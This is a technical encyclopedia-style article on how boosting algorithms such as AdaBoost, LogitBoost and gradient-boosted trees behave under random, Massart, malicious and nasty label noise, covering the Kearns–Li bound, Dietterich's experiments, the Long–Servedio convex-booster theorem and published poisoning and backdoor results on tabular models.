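# Boosting under malicious noise and smooth boosting

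## Background: boosting, weak learners and corrupted training data

Boosting is a family of machine learning methods that build one accurate classifier out of many poor ones. A boosting algorithm runs a simple learning procedure repeatedly on the same training data. Before each new round, it raises the weight of the examples that earlier classifiers misclassified, and at the end it combines all the resulting classifiers by vote. Robert Schapire introduced the technique in 1990. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Schapire published in 1997, is its best-known form.

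Boosting gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. If someone tampers with the data and mislabels an example, good classifiers will disagree with the false label, so the example can gain weight round after round. The harm depends on how the booster sets its weights and on what the person tampering with the data can do. Learning theory has exact definitions for both.

### The PAC model

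Most of the theory uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The model has a set X of possible inputs, such as all emails, and a *concept class* C, a set of functions that label every input +1 or −1. One unknown function c in C, the *target concept*, gives the true labels. The learner receives n pairs (x, c(x)), with each x drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and must output a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a new x drawn from D.

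Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, give the standard definition of PAC learning. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every target c in C and every distribution D, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The accuracy parameter ε is the acceptable error, and the confidence parameter δ allows for the occasional unrepresentative sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 19 runs in 20 should produce a hypothesis that is correct on at least 90 percent of inputs. Some algorithms succeed only for one particular D, such as the uniform distribution. Boosting in its usual form needs an algorithm that works for every D, because the booster keeps changing the distribution.

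### Weak learners and reweighting

A *strong learner* meets this definition for every ε above zero, while a *weak learner* does only slightly better than random guessing. On clean data, boosting converts a weak learner into a strong one. A black-box booster uses the weak learner only by running it and collecting its output.

Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, defines weak learning on a fixed sample, which is the form that matters here. Let the sample be (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), and let D_t be the weighting in round t: one non-negative number per example, adding up to 1. A hypothesis h may return any value between −1 and 1, with the sign as its prediction and the size as its confidence. It has *advantage* γ under D_t if

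½ · Σⱼ D_t(j) · |h(xⱼ) − yⱼ| ≤ ½ − γ.

When h returns only +1 or −1, each term |h(xⱼ) − yⱼ| is 0 or 2, so the left side is the total weight of the misclassified examples. For any weighting, a weak learner with γ = 0.05 therefore returns a hypothesis with weighted error of at most 45 percent.

A booster changes the weights on the examples because, on an unchanging distribution, a weak learner can keep meeting its guarantee without contributing anything new. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) describes such a learner, which classifies the same small set of examples correctly every time and guesses on everything else. To prevent repetition of this kind, the booster reduces the weight of examples that past hypotheses classified correctly.

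For example, suppose ten examples start with weight 0.1 each, and the first hypothesis gets three of them wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its advantage is 0.2. The booster doubles the weight of the three mistakes and rescales the weights to sum to 1, so each mistake has weight 0.2/1.3 ≈ 0.154 and each of the other seven examples has about 0.077. (Doubling is only for illustration; AdaBoost computes its factor from the weighted error.) Under the new weighting, the first hypothesis has an error of about 46 percent and an advantage of about 0.04. If the weak learner guarantees an advantage of at least 0.1, it cannot return that hypothesis in the next round.

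But suppose the hypothesis was right on one of the three "mistakes" and the label was false. That corrupted example's share of the weight has grown from 10 percent to 15 percent in one round, without any further action by the adversary.

After T rounds the booster combines its hypotheses into a score f(x) = Σₜ αₜhₜ(x), where the voting weights αₜ are non-negative and, in the simplest normalisation, add up to 1. The sign of f(x) is the final prediction. The *margin* of f on an example (x, y) is y·f(x). If hypotheses with voting weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 return +1, +1 and −1, the score is 0.6, so the margin is 0.6 if the label is +1 and −0.6 if it is −1. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the vote was not close. Flipping a label flips the sign of the margin, so a mislabelled example has a large negative margin when the vote strongly favours its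 true label.

The booster directly guarantees a low error on its sample. Extending this guarantee to D requires a sample that is large relative to the complexity of the hypotheses. The usual measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way.

Corrupted examples can make the weak learner's task impossible. A weak learner is supposed to succeed for *any* weighting of the sample, but if the sample contains both (x, +1) and (x, −1), and the booster puts half of the weight on each, every hypothesis has weighted error of exactly ½. With corrupted data, the guarantee can therefore only cover weightings that give the false examples a limited share of the weight, and whether the weightings stay within that limit depends on the booster.

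### Five models of corrupted data

*Random classification noise* is the mildest model and has no adversary. An input x is drawn from D, and its label is flipped with probability η, which is the same for every input. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* stresses that the learner must still approximate the clean target c. The rate η must be below ½, because at ½ every label is a fair coin flip.

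Uniform noise is comparatively harmless because an algorithm can correct for it. Suppose an algorithm needs the probability p that a correctly labelled example has some property, and flipping the label always changes whether the example has it. If each label is flipped with probability η, the property appears in the noisy data with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. With η = 0.3 and p = 0.8, that probability is 0.62, and solving for p gives (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.8. Any efficient algorithm that uses its data only to estimate such probabilities can therefore run on noisy labels, though it needs more examples as η approaches ½.

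Under *Massart noise*, each label flips independently, but the probability η(x) can vary with the input x, from 0 up to a bound η < ½. An adversary who knows the target may set these probabilities, but cannot change the inputs or choose which labels flip. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where a cursive "e" is more likely to be mistaken for an "a" than a capital letter is. The subtraction above no longer works, because there is no single η to subtract. The true label is still the more probable one at every input, so a learner with unlimited computing time could recover the target, but recovering it quickly is harder.

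Under *adversarial label noise*, an adversary who knows c and D picks a function that disagrees with c on at most a share η of the inputs (by probability under D), and the learner receives labels from that function. Where the two functions disagree, the label can be wrong every time rather than at random, so drawing more examples does not help. The adversary still cannot alter the inputs. In a slightly stronger version, *nasty classification noise*, the adversary sees the sample before choosing which labels to flip.

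This setting is also called *agnostic*, after Kearns, Schapire and Sellie's *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), which studies learning with virtually no assumptions about the function behind the labels. In this interpretation, the labels need not have been corrupted. The learner takes them as given and competes with the best function in the class. The two interpretations lead to different measures of error, one against the clean target and the other against the given labels, and a bound on one is not automatically a bound on the other.

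*Malicious noise*, which Valiant introduced in 1985, can corrupt inputs as well as labels. Each example in turn starts as a pair (x, c(x)), with x drawn from D. With probability η, independently of the other examples, an adversary replaces the pair with any other it likes, including one whose input D would never produce. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give the adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. It does not know future draws and cannot choose which examples to replace. A *strong* variant lets it see the entire clean sample, and which examples it can replace, before choosing any replacements.

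*Nasty noise* removes the last of these protections. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) let the adversary inspect the whole clean sample, then choose which examples to replace and what to replace them with. The only constraint is that the number of replaced examples must follow a binomial distribution with n trials and probability η, so about a fraction η of the sample is corrupted.

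A nasty adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, so it can delete every example of a rare kind. Suppose 1 percent of emails come in a rare format and η is 2 percent. Under malicious noise, about 98 percent of the rare examples survive, because they are no more likely to be corrupted than others. A nasty adversary can overwrite all of them with half of the corruptions it is allowed, leaving the learner with no evidence that the format exists.

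Both models describe data poisoning. Malicious noise fits an attacker who contributes a share of the training data but cannot remove what others contribute, and nasty noise fits one who can edit the finished dataset. Both models measure error over the whole distribution, so an attack that targets one test input and leaves overall accuracy intact does not count as a failure of the learner.

### How much malicious noise any learner can withstand

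Kearns and Li proved a ceiling that no algorithm can pass, whatever its running time or the size of its sample. For most concept classes, learning to accuracy ε is impossible if the malicious noise rate is at or above

ε / (1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit ε/(1 + ε) is about 9.1 percent, so 90 percent accuracy requires the share of corrupted examples to be below that. For 99 percent accuracy, the limit is just under 1 percent. Random classification noise, by contrast, does not rule out any level of accuracy, even at a rate of 30 or 40 percent.

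"Most concept classes" here means every class that contains two concepts for which there are four inputs such that both concepts accept the first input, both reject the second, only the first concept accepts the third, and only the second concept accepts the fourth. Practically every class of interest meets this condition. Kearns and Li required low error on positive and negative examples separately, but later authors, including Servedio, state the same threshold for ordinary error.

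A learner also needs more examples as the noise rate approaches the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε). According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner at a noise rate Δ below this ceiling needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

Equivalently, the bound means that noise at rate η forces an error of about η/(1 − η) for deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same answer on the same input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a randomized hypothesis can achieve half that error, and gave an algorithm whose sample size grows only linearly with the VC dimension. The lower bounds use two possible targets that look identical in the data but disagree on one input with a lot of probability. A deterministic hypothesis must choose one label for that input, so it may add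 the input's full probability to its error, whereas a coin flip adds half of it whichever target is true. When no single input has that much probability, Blanc can also convert the randomized hypothesis into a deterministic one with similar error. Boosters usually output the sign of a weighted vote, which is deterministic, so the Kearns–Li bound remains the natural benchmark for them.

The table lists the lowest error, measured against the clean target, that a learner with unlimited computing time can guarantee. The last three rows follow Blanc, and the percentages are for η = 5 percent.

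| Noise at rate η | What the adversary controls | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomized hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | nothing | arbitrarily small | arbitrarily small |
| Massart | each label's chance of flipping, up to η | arbitrarily small | arbitrarily small |
| Adversarial label | labels on a chosen share of inputs | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| Malicious | inputs and labels of a random share of examples | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | half of that (2.6%) |
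| Nasty | inputs and labels of a chosen share of examples | 2η (10%) | 3η/2 (7.5%) if it must work for every D |

By this measure, adversarial label noise does more damage than malicious noise, even though its adversary cannot change the inputs. Its adversary can choose which examples to mislabel, and this matters more than being able to replace randomly selected examples with arbitrary ones. The usual ranking of noise models from mild to harsh is therefore only a rough guide, at least when computing time is unlimited.

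Kearns and Li showed that a hypothesis which nearly minimises the number of disagreements with a large enough sample has error below ε whenever the malicious noise rate is under ε/4, which is within a constant factor of the maximum tolerable rate, ε/(1 + ε). However, finding that hypothesis may require searching the whole class, which for many classes takes longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Servedio noted in 2003 that the best efficient algorithms for learning linear threshold functions, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, tolerated malicious noise only at rates well below ε/(1 + ε).

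## How AdaBoost moves weight onto corrupted examples

AdaBoost keeps one weight for each of its m training examples, and at the start every weight is 1/m. Round t has four steps:

1. Run the weak learner on the current weighting Dₜ and receive a hypothesis hₜ, which here always returns +1 or −1.
2. Add up the weight of the examples that hₜ misclassifies. This sum is the weighted error, errₜ.
3. Give hₜ the vote weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − errₜ)/errₜ).
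4. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by exp(αₜ) and of every other example by exp(−αₜ). Then divide all the weights by their new total, Zₜ, so that they add up to 1 again.

The αₜ are the voting weights in the final score f(x). A hypothesis with a weighted error of 0.1 gets a voting weight of about 1.10, one with an error of 0.4 gets about 0.20, and one with an error of ½ gets 0.

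Steps 3 and 4 reduce to two simple factors. The formula for αₜ makes exp(αₜ) equal to √((1 − errₜ)/errₜ). Before the update, the misclassified examples hold errₜ of the weight and the others hold 1 − errₜ, so the new total is

Zₜ = errₜ · √((1 − errₜ)/errₜ) + (1 − errₜ) · √(errₜ/(1 − errₜ)) = 2√(errₜ(1 − errₜ)).

Dividing by Zₜ shows what happens to each example:

- a misclassified example's weight changes by a factor of 1/(2 · errₜ);
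- a correctly classified example's weight changes by a factor of 1/(2(1 − errₜ)).

The misclassified examples together held errₜ of the weight, so they now hold errₜ/(2 · errₜ) = ½. Under the new weights, hₜ has an error of ½, so the weak learner cannot return it in the next round. In the earlier case of ten examples and three mistakes, AdaBoost would raise the weight of each misclassified example from 0.1 to 0.167 and lower the weight of each of the other seven to 0.071.

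The exponential comes from a function that AdaBoost minimises. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, describe AdaBoost as coordinate descent on the sum of exp(−yⱼF(xⱼ)) over the sample, where F is the weighted vote so far. Each round picks the hypothesis along which this sum falls fastest, then the vote weight αₜ (step 3) that minimises the sum. An example's weight is proportional to its term in the sum, exp(−yF(x)), where yF(x) is the margin before the votes are rescaled to add up to 1. An example with margin −3 therefore has e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of an example with margin +3.

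### How fast the corrupted share grows

Suppose that 1 percent of the sample is corrupted, and that every weak hypothesis has a weighted error of 0.4 and disagrees with all the corrupted labels, as hypotheses close to the target would. Each update multiplies the weight of the corrupted examples by 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25. Their combined share is 3.1 percent after 5 updates, 9.3 percent after 10, 35.5 percent after 16 and 44.4 percent after 17.

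At that point, a hypothesis that disagreed with all the corrupted labels would have an error of at least 44.4 percent, but the weak learner must return one with an error of at most 40 percent. The next hypothesis must therefore agree with the labels on at least a tenth of the corrupted weight, even if it is right on every clean example. AdaBoost gives it the same vote of 0.20 as the earlier hypotheses, because the vote depends only on the error under the current weighting.

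This example assumes that the weak learner does well on the clean examples. After 16 updates, the corrupted examples account for 35.5 of the 40 percentage points of permitted error, so the hypothesis can misclassify only about 7 percent of the clean weight. A weak learner that cannot do that well must start fitting false labels earlier, and it may stop working altogether. Servedio considers a weak learner that tolerates up to 10 percent noisy examples, run on a sample with 1 percent noise. If the booster lets single weights reach 20/m, the noisy share can rise to 20 percent, which is more than the learner can handle, so he caps the weights. In the example above, each corrupted example passes 10/m after 11 updates and 20/m after 14.

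Constant disagreement is a simplification, but relaxing it only slows the growth. If each hypothesis disagrees with three quarters of the corrupted weight, the share grows by a factor of about 1.15 per round and passes 40 percent after 28 updates. Starting with fewer corrupted examples does not help much either. With constant disagreement, the share passes 40 percent after 17 updates if 1 percent of the examples are corrupted, and after 27 if 0.1 percent are.

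More accurate hypotheses make the problem worse. With a weighted error of 0.3, the factor is 1.67 and the corrupted share exceeds the permitted error after 7 updates. In the extreme case, the first hypothesis is the target itself. Its only mistakes are the corrupted examples, so its weighted error is 0.01, and a single update multiplies their weight by 50, from 1 percent of the total to 50 percent. On the reweighted examples passed to the weak learner, the target then does no better than random guessing.

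One might hope to stop AdaBoost before the corrupted examples take over, but its guarantee needs many more rounds than that. Every misclassified example contributes at least 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the average contribution after T rounds is Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T. This product is therefore an upper bound on the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong. With errors of 0.4, each Zₜ is about 0.98, and the bound falls below 1 percent only after 226 rounds. In general, the takeover needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ, for a fixed starting share, whereas AdaBoost's guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/γ². The weaker the weak learner, the wider the gap. (In practice the vote may become accurate long before the bound guarantees it, so early stopping can still be useful.)

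### Dietterich's experiments with noisy labels

The best-known early measurement of this effect is by Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. All three methods combine trees grown by C4.5, a standard decision-tree program of the time:

- Boosting used AdaBoost.M1, a version of AdaBoost that also handles more than two classes, with at most 100 trees.
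- Bagging trained each of 200 trees on m examples drawn from the training set with replacement.
- Randomization grew 200 trees on the full training set, choosing at random among the 20 best splits at every node.

On 33 datasets from the UCI repository, without added noise, boosting did best. It was significantly better than a single tree on 17 datasets and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on 8 and lost to it on 1, and it beat randomization on 7 and lost to it on 1. The other differences were not significant.

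Dietterich then changed 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels in nine of the datasets to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives AdaBoost's significant wins, losses and ties at each noise level.

| Wrong labels | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

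At 5 percent noise AdaBoost had already lost its lead, and at 20 percent it was worse than a single ordinary tree on six of the nine datasets. These counts are somewhat rough, because Dietterich warned that his significance test finds differences too often, and because he had chosen the nine datasets for showing a difference between at least two of the ensemble methods. But he based that choice on results without added noise, where AdaBoost was ahead, so it does not explain why AdaBoost fell behind.

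He also measured the weights directly, on a medical dataset called "sick". With 560 corrupted examples among 2,800, the corrupted 20 percent quickly gained half of AdaBoost's weight, so the average corrupted example weighed four times as much as the average clean one. The update rule may explain why the share settled near one half. After every update, the examples that the last tree misclassified hold exactly half of the weight, and if these are mostly the corrupted ones, the corrupted share will be close to half. The individual trees had error rates near 45 percent, little better than guessing. On the clean version of the data, AdaBoost had been the most accurate of the three methods.

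Bagging improved relative to the single tree as the noise increased. Dietterich suggested that this was because each bagged tree is trained without about 37 percent of the training examples, including some of the mislabelled ones, so no single false label affects every tree. He did not test this explanation.

His noise was random, so the experiment does not measure what an adversary could do.

### Logistic loss limits the weight but not the share

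The exponential function may be why AdaBoost puts so much weight on corrupted examples, since it lets the weight of a single example grow without limit relative to the others. LogitBoost, which Jerome Friedman and colleagues introduced in 1998, replaces exp(−z) with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin before any rescaling. For a badly misclassified example with a margin of −10, the exponential loss is about 22,000 and the logistic loss is about 10. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, give the logistic loss's lower values at negative margins as the usual explanation for LogitBoost's better resistance to noise.

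In both methods an example's raw weight, before division by the total, is the steepness of the loss at its margin. For the logistic loss this is

1 / (1 + exp(z)),

which is ½ at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin becomes very negative. No example can ever have a raw weight above 1, however often the hypotheses get it wrong.

But the weak learner responds to relative weights, and the raw weights of the clean examples shrink towards zero as the booster learns them. Suppose again that 1 percent of the examples are corrupted, and that every clean example has margin +z and every corrupted example has margin −z. The table shows how the corrupted examples' share of the total weight changes as z grows, meaning the vote becomes more confident.

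| Margins | Logistic weight, clean example | Logistic weight, corrupted example | Corrupted share, logistic | Corrupted share, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| ±2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| ±4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 35.5% | 96.8% |
| ±6 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 80.3% | 99.9% |

As the margin grows from 2 to 6 under the logistic loss, a corrupted example's raw weight barely changes, but the corrupted share rises from 7 percent to 80 percent, almost entirely because the clean weights fall. The ratio between a corrupted and a clean weight is exp(z) for the logistic loss and exp(2z) for the exponential loss, so the corrupted share still rises under the logistic loss but reaches any given value at exactly twice the margin. A real booster would start fitting the corrupted labels before the share became this extreme, so the lower rows show the pressure on it rather than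 a state it would reach. Long and Servedio's proof that random label noise can defeat every convex potential booster also covers LogitBoost.

### What this means for gradient-boosted trees

Most boosting today uses gradient-boosted trees, through libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For two-class problems they usually minimise the logistic loss, but they do not pass a reweighted sample to a separate weak learner. Each new tree adds a correction to the current score. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, gives the objective that XGBoost minimises in round t:

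Σᵢ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + fₜ(xᵢ)) + Ω(fₜ).

Here l is the loss, ŷᵢ is the score from the earlier trees, fₜ is the new tree, and Ω is a penalty on the number of leaves and the size of their values. XGBoost approximates the loss using its first and second derivatives at the current score. If G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives, respectively, over the examples in a leaf, the best value for the leaf is −G/(H + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values.

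With the logistic loss, each example's contribution to G has size 1/(1 + exp(z)), equal to its LogitBoost weight, and pushes the leaf towards the example's label. In a region where the current score is +5 and the true label is +1, a clean example contributes 0.0067 and a mislabelled one contributes 0.993 in the opposite direction, so one false label outweighs up to 148 clean examples in the same leaf.

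But as the score in the leaf falls, the clean examples regain their weight, and the two sides balance when the score equals the logarithm of the number of clean examples per mislabelled one. With 148 clean neighbours, that score is 5, so the prediction remains correct. The false label can change the prediction only if later trees separate it from its clean neighbours. The damage therefore depends on how finely the trees can divide the inputs, as well as on the loss.

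### Attacks on gradient-boosted trees

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) measures an attack that makes this separation as easy as possible. To make the model predict the wrong label for one particular row, the attacker overwrites one to five randomly chosen training rows with exact copies of that row, but with the wrong label. The paper mainly studies neural networks that read a table without training on it, but it also tests three conventionally trained models, including CatBoost.

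The experiment used 30 public two-class datasets with numerical features, each cut to at most 3,000 rows, and 1,480 target rows in all. Five poisoned rows made up at most 1.2 percent of the training data. CatBoost ran with its default settings (1,000 trees of depth six, no early stopping), and Alparslan retrained it for every target row and every number of copies. The table shows the percentage of previously correct predictions that the attack reversed, averaged over the datasets.

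| Wrong-label copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 52 | 80 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Random forest | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with their true labels, and no prediction of these three models changed from right to wrong. The false label was therefore responsible, not the duplication. The share of CatBoost's predictions affected by a single mislabeled copy ranged from 10 percent on a dataset of electricity prices to 100 percent on three other datasets.

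Boosting alone does not explain these results. A random forest trains its trees independently and never raises the weight of a difficult example, yet one copy reversed nearly all of its predictions. Logistic regression minimises the same loss that gradient-boosted trees usually do, but its predictions hardly changed. The random forest's trees keep splitting until every leaf is pure, so they can isolate a single row, which a linear model cannot do. Logistic regression was more stable, but it was also the least accurate of the three before the attack. In a booster, the logistic weights probably keep a false label influential over hundreds of rounds, and flexible trees then turn that influence into a wrong prediction. This is an inference, because the experiment did not record CatBoost's internal weights.

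Under the noise models, an attack on a single row does not count as a failure of the learner. Backdoor attacks affect more inputs. The attacker plants training rows that pair a pattern, the trigger, with a label the attacker chooses, so that the trained model gives that label to any input containing the trigger. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tests this on five tabular datasets against XGBoost and three neural networks, and reports success rates close to 100 percent in most cases. Its attacker changes inputs as well as labels, so the attack goes beyond label noise and is closer to the malicious and nasty models.

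Attacks on overall accuracy have had more moderate effects. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the more damaging of two label-poisoning attacks reduced XGBoost's mean accuracy on 24 datasets from 86.2 percent to 81.4 percent. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) randomly flipped between 10 and 100 percent of the training labels in a collection of 8,054 malware samples from seven families. XGBoost, LightGBM and an ordinary gradient boosting machine all reached about 98 percent accuracy on clean data. As the share of false labels rose, the ordinary machine held up well, while XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy much faster, at nearly the same rate as each other. *ITBoost* (2026) describes modern gradient boosters as fundamentally susceptible to label noise, but such large differences between closely related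 programs suggest that settings such as tree size and regularisation matter a great deal. One malware dataset is not enough to show which setting was responsible.

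## Why convex-potential boosters fail, and boosters that give up on examples

LogitBoost reduces the influence of a false label but doesn't remove it. Long and Servedio proved that switching to another convex loss of the usual kind, even one that penalizes errors less heavily, cannot solve this problem. Random classification noise at any rate above zero is enough to make these losses fail, even without an adversary, and the dataset in their proof has only four examples.

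### The theorem

A *convex potential function* φ assigns a loss to every margin z. Long and Servedio require φ to be convex and never increasing, with a continuous slope that is negative at z = 0, and to approach 0 as z grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, as does the loss behind MadaBoost, an AdaBoost variant from 2000. MadaBoost's loss equals 1 − z for negative margins and exp(−z) for positive ones, so no example's raw weight exceeds 1.

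A convex potential booster adjusts one weight αᵢ at a time to lower the average of φ(yF(x)), where φ is a convex function and F(x) = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ(x) combines a fixed set of base classifiers hᵢ. AdaBoost does this with the exponential loss as φ. If the labels are clean and some weighted vote of the base classifiers classifies every example correctly, AdaBoost and similar boosters find a perfect classifier this way.

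Long and Servedio showed that for any convex potential φ and any noise rate η between 0 and ½, there is a dataset that some vote classifies perfectly, but on which the booster fails once noise has flipped each label with probability η. The booster then produces a classifier that misclassifies half of the clean examples, which is no better than random guessing. Collecting more data does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the flipped labels appear in exactly the proportion η.

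The theorem describes an idealised booster, and some published algorithms choose their step sizes differently. Long and Servedio do not claim that the theorem applies exactly to each of these algorithms, but they expect them to have the same weakness.

### Four examples and two base classifiers

Each input is a point (x₁, x₂), and the two base classifiers return its coordinates: h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂. All the examples have the label +1:

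- one *large-margin* example at (1, 0);
- two *penalizers*, both at (γ, −γ);
- one *puller* at (γ, 5γ).

Here 0 < γ < 1/6. The first coordinate alone classifies everything correctly, and on the clean data h₁ has an advantage of at least γ/2 under every weighting, so h₁ is a valid weak hypothesis.

With votes α₁ and α₂, the large-margin example scores α₁, each penalizer scores γ(α₁ − α₂), and the puller scores γ(α₁ + 5α₂). The penalizers are therefore misclassified when α₂ exceeds α₁.

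On clean data, the booster can drive every loss towards zero by raising α₁ without limit. With noise, raising α₁ also increases the loss on flipped examples. Take the exponential loss, γ = 0.05 and 10 percent noise. An example with score s then has an average loss of 0.9 · exp(−s) + 0.1 · exp(s), which is lowest at s ≈ 1.1. Giving the penalizers and the puller that score using x₁ alone would require α₁ ≈ 22. The loss on a flipped copy of the large-margin example would then be about exp(22), or more than 3 billion.

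So α₁ has to stay near 1, which leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero. The remaining way to reduce the loss is to increase α₂. This raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's score, and there are only two penalizers. The table compares the best vote that uses x₁ alone with the vote that minimises the loss.

| Example | Score with votes (1.28, 0) | Average loss | Score with votes (1.27, 2.01) | Average loss |
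|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1.28 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
| Each penalizer | 0.064 | 0.95 | −0.037 | 1.03 |
| Puller | 0.064 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Mean of all four | | 0.866 | | 0.839 |

Compared with the correct vote, the minimiser has a loss that is 0.26 lower on the puller and 0.08 higher on each penalizer. Its overall loss is lower than the correct vote's, but its error rate is 50 percent.

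The general proof follows the same route. The derivatives of the loss with respect to α₁ and α₂ are both zero at any minimum. Long and Servedio look for a solution with α₂ = (1 + γ)α₁ and show that, for every φ and η, some γ below 1/6 makes both derivatives zero at such a point. Since the total loss is convex, that point is a global minimum. Each penalizer scores −γ²α₁ there, which is negative.

### How weak the weak hypothesis has to be

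The dataset's parameter γ depends on the loss and the noise rate. Setting α₁ = α₂ in the two equations gives the threshold for γ, and for every γ below it the booster misclassifies the penalizers and fails. The table shows this threshold for two losses.

| Flipped labels | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.0085 |

At 10 percent noise the logistic loss is only slightly safer. At 1 percent it is much safer, because a flipped label has a bounded effect on the votes. The failure then appears only when h₁ has a guaranteed advantage of less than half a percentage point. The theorem shows that no convex potential booster tolerates a fixed noise rate for *every* γ. It still allows a tolerated rate that shrinks as γ does, which is the kind of guarantee smooth boosters have.

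The base classifiers above return small fractions, whereas most weak learners return +1 or −1. To check that this difference did not cause the failure, Long and Servedio built 100 datasets with 21 features, each equal to +1 or −1. Every dataset had 1,000 large-margin examples, 1,000 pullers and 2,000 penalizers. On the large-margin examples, all the features agree with the label. On the pullers, the first 11 features agree and the last 10 disagree. On the penalizers, 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 agree.

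A plain majority vote over all 21 features classifies every clean example correctly. Noise and the pullers push a booster towards a vote over the first 11 features, which misclassifies the penalizers. With 10 percent of labels flipped and 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost. No proof accompanies this experiment, but the ranking is consistent with a gentler loss helping a little.

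### Early stopping and limits on the votes

Two common remedies for overfitting are to stop boosting early and to limit the total size of the votes. Neither restores the guarantee.

Long and Servedio use a rotation to show that early stopping doesn't prevent the failure. The loss depends on the votes only through the scores, so rotating the four points around the origin rotates the minimiser with them. They rotate the dataset until the bad minimiser lies exactly on one coordinate axis, and show that the loss initially falls fastest in that direction. The booster therefore chooses that coordinate in round one, reaches the minimum immediately and stays there, so stopping after one round gives the same classifier as stopping after a thousand.

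If the sum |α₁| + |α₂| is limited to C, the counterexample uses a different dataset, with one positive example at (2γ, −γ) and another, with slightly less weight, at (−γ, 2γ). When γ is tiny compared with 1/C, no permitted vote can move any score far from zero. Every smooth loss is almost a straight line over such a short range, so the booster gains about as much from raising a correct score as from raising a wrong one. It gives its whole vote to the first coordinate and misclassifies the second example, which has nearly half the weight.

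This last result is less damaging than the others. The same calculation works without noise, so the failure comes from a limit that is too tight for the data. Long and Servedio also fix C before seeing the data. They suspect that choosing it adaptively would not help, but they did not prove it.

### Is the loss or the linear vote at fault?

Many later papers summarised the theorem as "label noise defeats convex losses". Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the convex loss is the wrong component to blame.

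They start from a puzzle about losses such as the logistic loss. These losses are *proper*, which means that the expected loss is lowest when a model reports the true probability of each label. With 10 percent noise, the true probability of the label +1 is 0.9 at every point in the dataset. A model that reported 0.9 everywhere would therefore have the lowest possible loss and would classify every example correctly. Yet minimising the loss gives a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin flip.

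This happens because a linear vote cannot output a probability of 0.9 at every point. Under the exponential loss, that would require a score of 1.1 everywhere. The large-margin example needs α₁ = 1.1 to reach that score, while the penalizers and the puller together need α₁ = 22 when γ is 0.05. The model is too rigid to fit them all, so the booster has to trade some examples off against others. Long and Servedio had made a similar observation when they explained why their theorem does not contradict earlier proofs that AdaBoost approaches the best possible accuracy. Those proofs assume that votes over the base classifiers can approximate any function, which makes the trade-off unnecessary.

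Mansour and colleagues support their diagnosis with an algorithm, ModaBoost, which minimises a convex loss but can build classifiers other than linear votes. In each round it selects a region of the input space, runs the weak learner on the examples there, and adds the new hypothesis to the score only inside that region. If the region is always the whole space, ModaBoost produces a linear vote and fails on Long and Servedio's data like any other convex booster. If the region is a leaf of the current tree, it produces a decision tree and succeeds on the same data after one round.

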